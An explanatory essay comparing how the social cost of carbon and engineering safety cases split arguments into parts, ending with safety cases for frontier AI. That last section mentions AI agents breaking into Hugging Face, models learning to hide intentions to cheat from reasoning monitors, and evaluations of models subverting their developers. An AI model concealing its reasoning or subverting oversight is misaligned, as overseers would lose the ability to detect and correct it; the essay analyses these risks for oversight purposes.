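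Interest rates are evidence of how people trade their own money now for money later. They provide little evidence of what people today owe to those who aren't born yet and so can't take part in any market. It can still be reasonable to use them, for instance because a government could invest the money and leave future people richer. That is an argument about what governments should do, and more careful checking of interest-rate data won't settle it.

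Splitting the estimate into modules doesn't put all the value choices in one place either. GIVE ties the value of a death to income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income per person counts as about $1 million instead of $10 million. The damage module contains this choice alongside medical evidence about heat. A health expert could approve the evidence without noticing the choice, or without thinking it was theirs to make.

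Governments also have to decide whose damage counts. Friedman, a journalist, reports that White House economists put the social cost of carbon at $42 under Obama (about $51 in 2020 dollars), the first Trump administration lowered it to less than $5, and it rose to $190 under Biden. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric* traces both choices to federal guidance from 2003. At 7 percent, $100 of damage in a century counts as about 12 cents. These two choices can therefore lower the estimate from $190 to under $5 without disputing any climate science.

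### The US government drops the number

President Trump signed an executive order on January 20, 2025, disbanding the group responsible for the federal estimate, Argus Media reports. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then announced that it was revisiting the Biden-era figure. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gases.

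*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) repeats the order's claim that the social cost of carbon has logical deficiencies and a poor basis in science. Clark expects agencies to have to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) notes an exception for laws that plainly require a dollar value. Even then, agencies should do the minimum and normally count only domestic effects.

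Clark argues, according to Argus Media, that the uncertainties are too great and the figures could mislead the public. The uncertainties are great, but an agency that leaves climate damage out of its cost–benefit total gets the same total as if the damage were $0 a tonne, well below the $44 at the bottom of GIVE's range. An official who objects only to the discount rate could use 3 percent and get $80.

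### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Unlike the social cost of carbon, which quantifies harm, a safety case has to justify a decision to go ahead.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support it, and evidence supports the goals at the bottom. The strategy does a similar job to the warrant in Toulmin's model. Here is a small example for a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway:

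```text
Goal 1. The crossing is acceptably safe.
  Context: Up to 60 trains and 2,000 cars a day.
  Strategy: Show that each known hazard is under control.
    Goal 2. The barriers are down before any train arrives.
      Evidence: Timing records for 500 trains.
    Goal 3. No car can get trapped between the barriers.
      (undeveloped)
```

The notation marks an undeveloped goal with a small diamond, which works rather like a `sorry` in Lean. Different engineers can work on goals 2 and 3, and a reviewer can see that goal 3 still needs an argument.

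Goals 2 and 3 support goal 1 only if there are no other serious hazards. If low sun hides the warning lights from drivers on winter mornings and nobody has thought of it, both goals can have excellent evidence even though the crossing is dangerous. You could add a fourth goal, that the list of hazards is complete, but the evidence for it would mostly be that competent people had looked for others and found none.

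### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent review, published in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most likely leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger had been part of the plane's design for decades, and in his view a careful safety case would have revealed it and prevented the accident. But the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

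When BAE Systems handed over its share of the work on the Nimrod safety case, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". These gaps were on record, as they would be in Lean. But a `sorry` leaves the final theorem unproved, whereas officials could accept the safety case's overall conclusion without resolving the open hazards. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" and making them much shorter, so that people would read them and look for dangers.

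### Recording how sure people are

Some engineers attach a probability to each part of a safety case. If the case needs every part and the doubts about them are independent, they can multiply these probabilities to get one for the whole case. More elaborate methods, such as Bayesian networks, can also represent doubts that have a common cause.

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen of these methods in 2017 and found that each could give implausible results. If a method averages 99, 99, 99 and 10 percent, the result is about 77 percent, even if the system is unsafe without the last part. A precise total can also make people forget that the inputs were guesses.

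Another approach is to write down specific reasons why a claim might be false and try to eliminate them. For goal 2, one doubt might be that the timing tests all took place in dry weather. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed measuring confidence by how many of these doubts an argument has eliminated. This gives engineers specific problems to investigate. But an argument that eliminates nine small doubts and leaves a serious one still scores nine out of ten, and the list of doubts may be incomplete, just as a list of hazards may be.

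### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies developing the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and described safety cases as one way to do this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since worked with other researchers to outline what the arguments could look like.

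One 2024 outline argues that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. To show that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks, you list the ways it could help, choose test tasks to represent each one, and show that the model fails them. This argument has become much harder to make since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A second outline, from 2025, allows for a model that is capable of harm and may attempt it. It argues that an AI agent working inside a company won't manage to leak secret data. A team first sets up models to try to steal data in a test environment. The argument holds only if the team brings out the model's full ability, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the company is cautious when it uses the test results to predict what will happen in real use. If the team does its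 job badly, the safeguards will look better than they are.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

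OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment (getting the model to behave as intended), containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to training, not deployment. They recommend attacking the company's own sandboxes to find gaps and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run.

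In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. He doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. The level crossing example has the same problem, but it is more serious here because a capable model might look for a route that nobody had listed.

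By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so others can limit the harm if one fails. As with checking a proof with two kernels, this works best if the layers fail independently.

A change in one part can alter what another part's results mean, as with economic growth in GIVE. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may reveal an intention to cheat. If the model were rewarded in training for reasoning that looked innocent, it might learn to leave such intentions out. It would then look better in some alignment tests but be harder to monitor. The guidelines therefore recommend hiding this reasoning from the automated graders used in training.

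The same problem affects a review by outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
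- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If the last claim is false, a record of internal use with no known attempts is weak evidence for the third claim. An assessor who received only the usage records could not tell whether the last claim is true.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

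### What a split can settle

Neither kind of argument meets all four conditions that make a formal proof safe to divide:

| Condition | Social cost of carbon | Safety case for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Each part states what it assumes and delivers | Mostly, because the modules exchange numbers | Partly, because people can interpret a word like "subversion" differently |
| A part that passes is correct | No, each module gives an estimate | No, a failed attack may only mean that the testers missed something |
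| Nothing outside the list can change the result | No, GIVE leaves out migration and conflict, for example | No, the list of hazards may be incomplete |
| Correct parts make a correct whole | Yes, given the formula and a shared growth path | Only if the strategy is sound |

An error in one part matters less for an estimate of the social cost of carbon than for a safety case. Deaths account for about $90 of GIVE's $185 estimate, so if the true figure for deaths were 20 percent lower, the total would fall by about $18 and still be useful. In a safety case, one missing hazard can make the conclusion false even if everything else is right.

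Splitting an argument can still show people what they disagree about. Two officials who argue over whether carbon costs $80 or $185 a tonne may find that they accept the same forecasts, climate model and damage estimates, and differ only over the discount rate. An engineer who distrusts a safety case can object to a particular goal, and whoever wrote the case then has a specific objection to answer.

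This works only if somebody has to respond. Clark could dismiss the social cost of carbon as a whole without naming the module he objected to, and nobody had to close the Nimrod's open hazards before accepting its safety case. OpenAI's proposed veto would give objections more force, although the leaders who would hold it work for the company that wants to train the model. The two officials can ask economists what interest rates have been, but they must decide for themselves how much weight to give future people.
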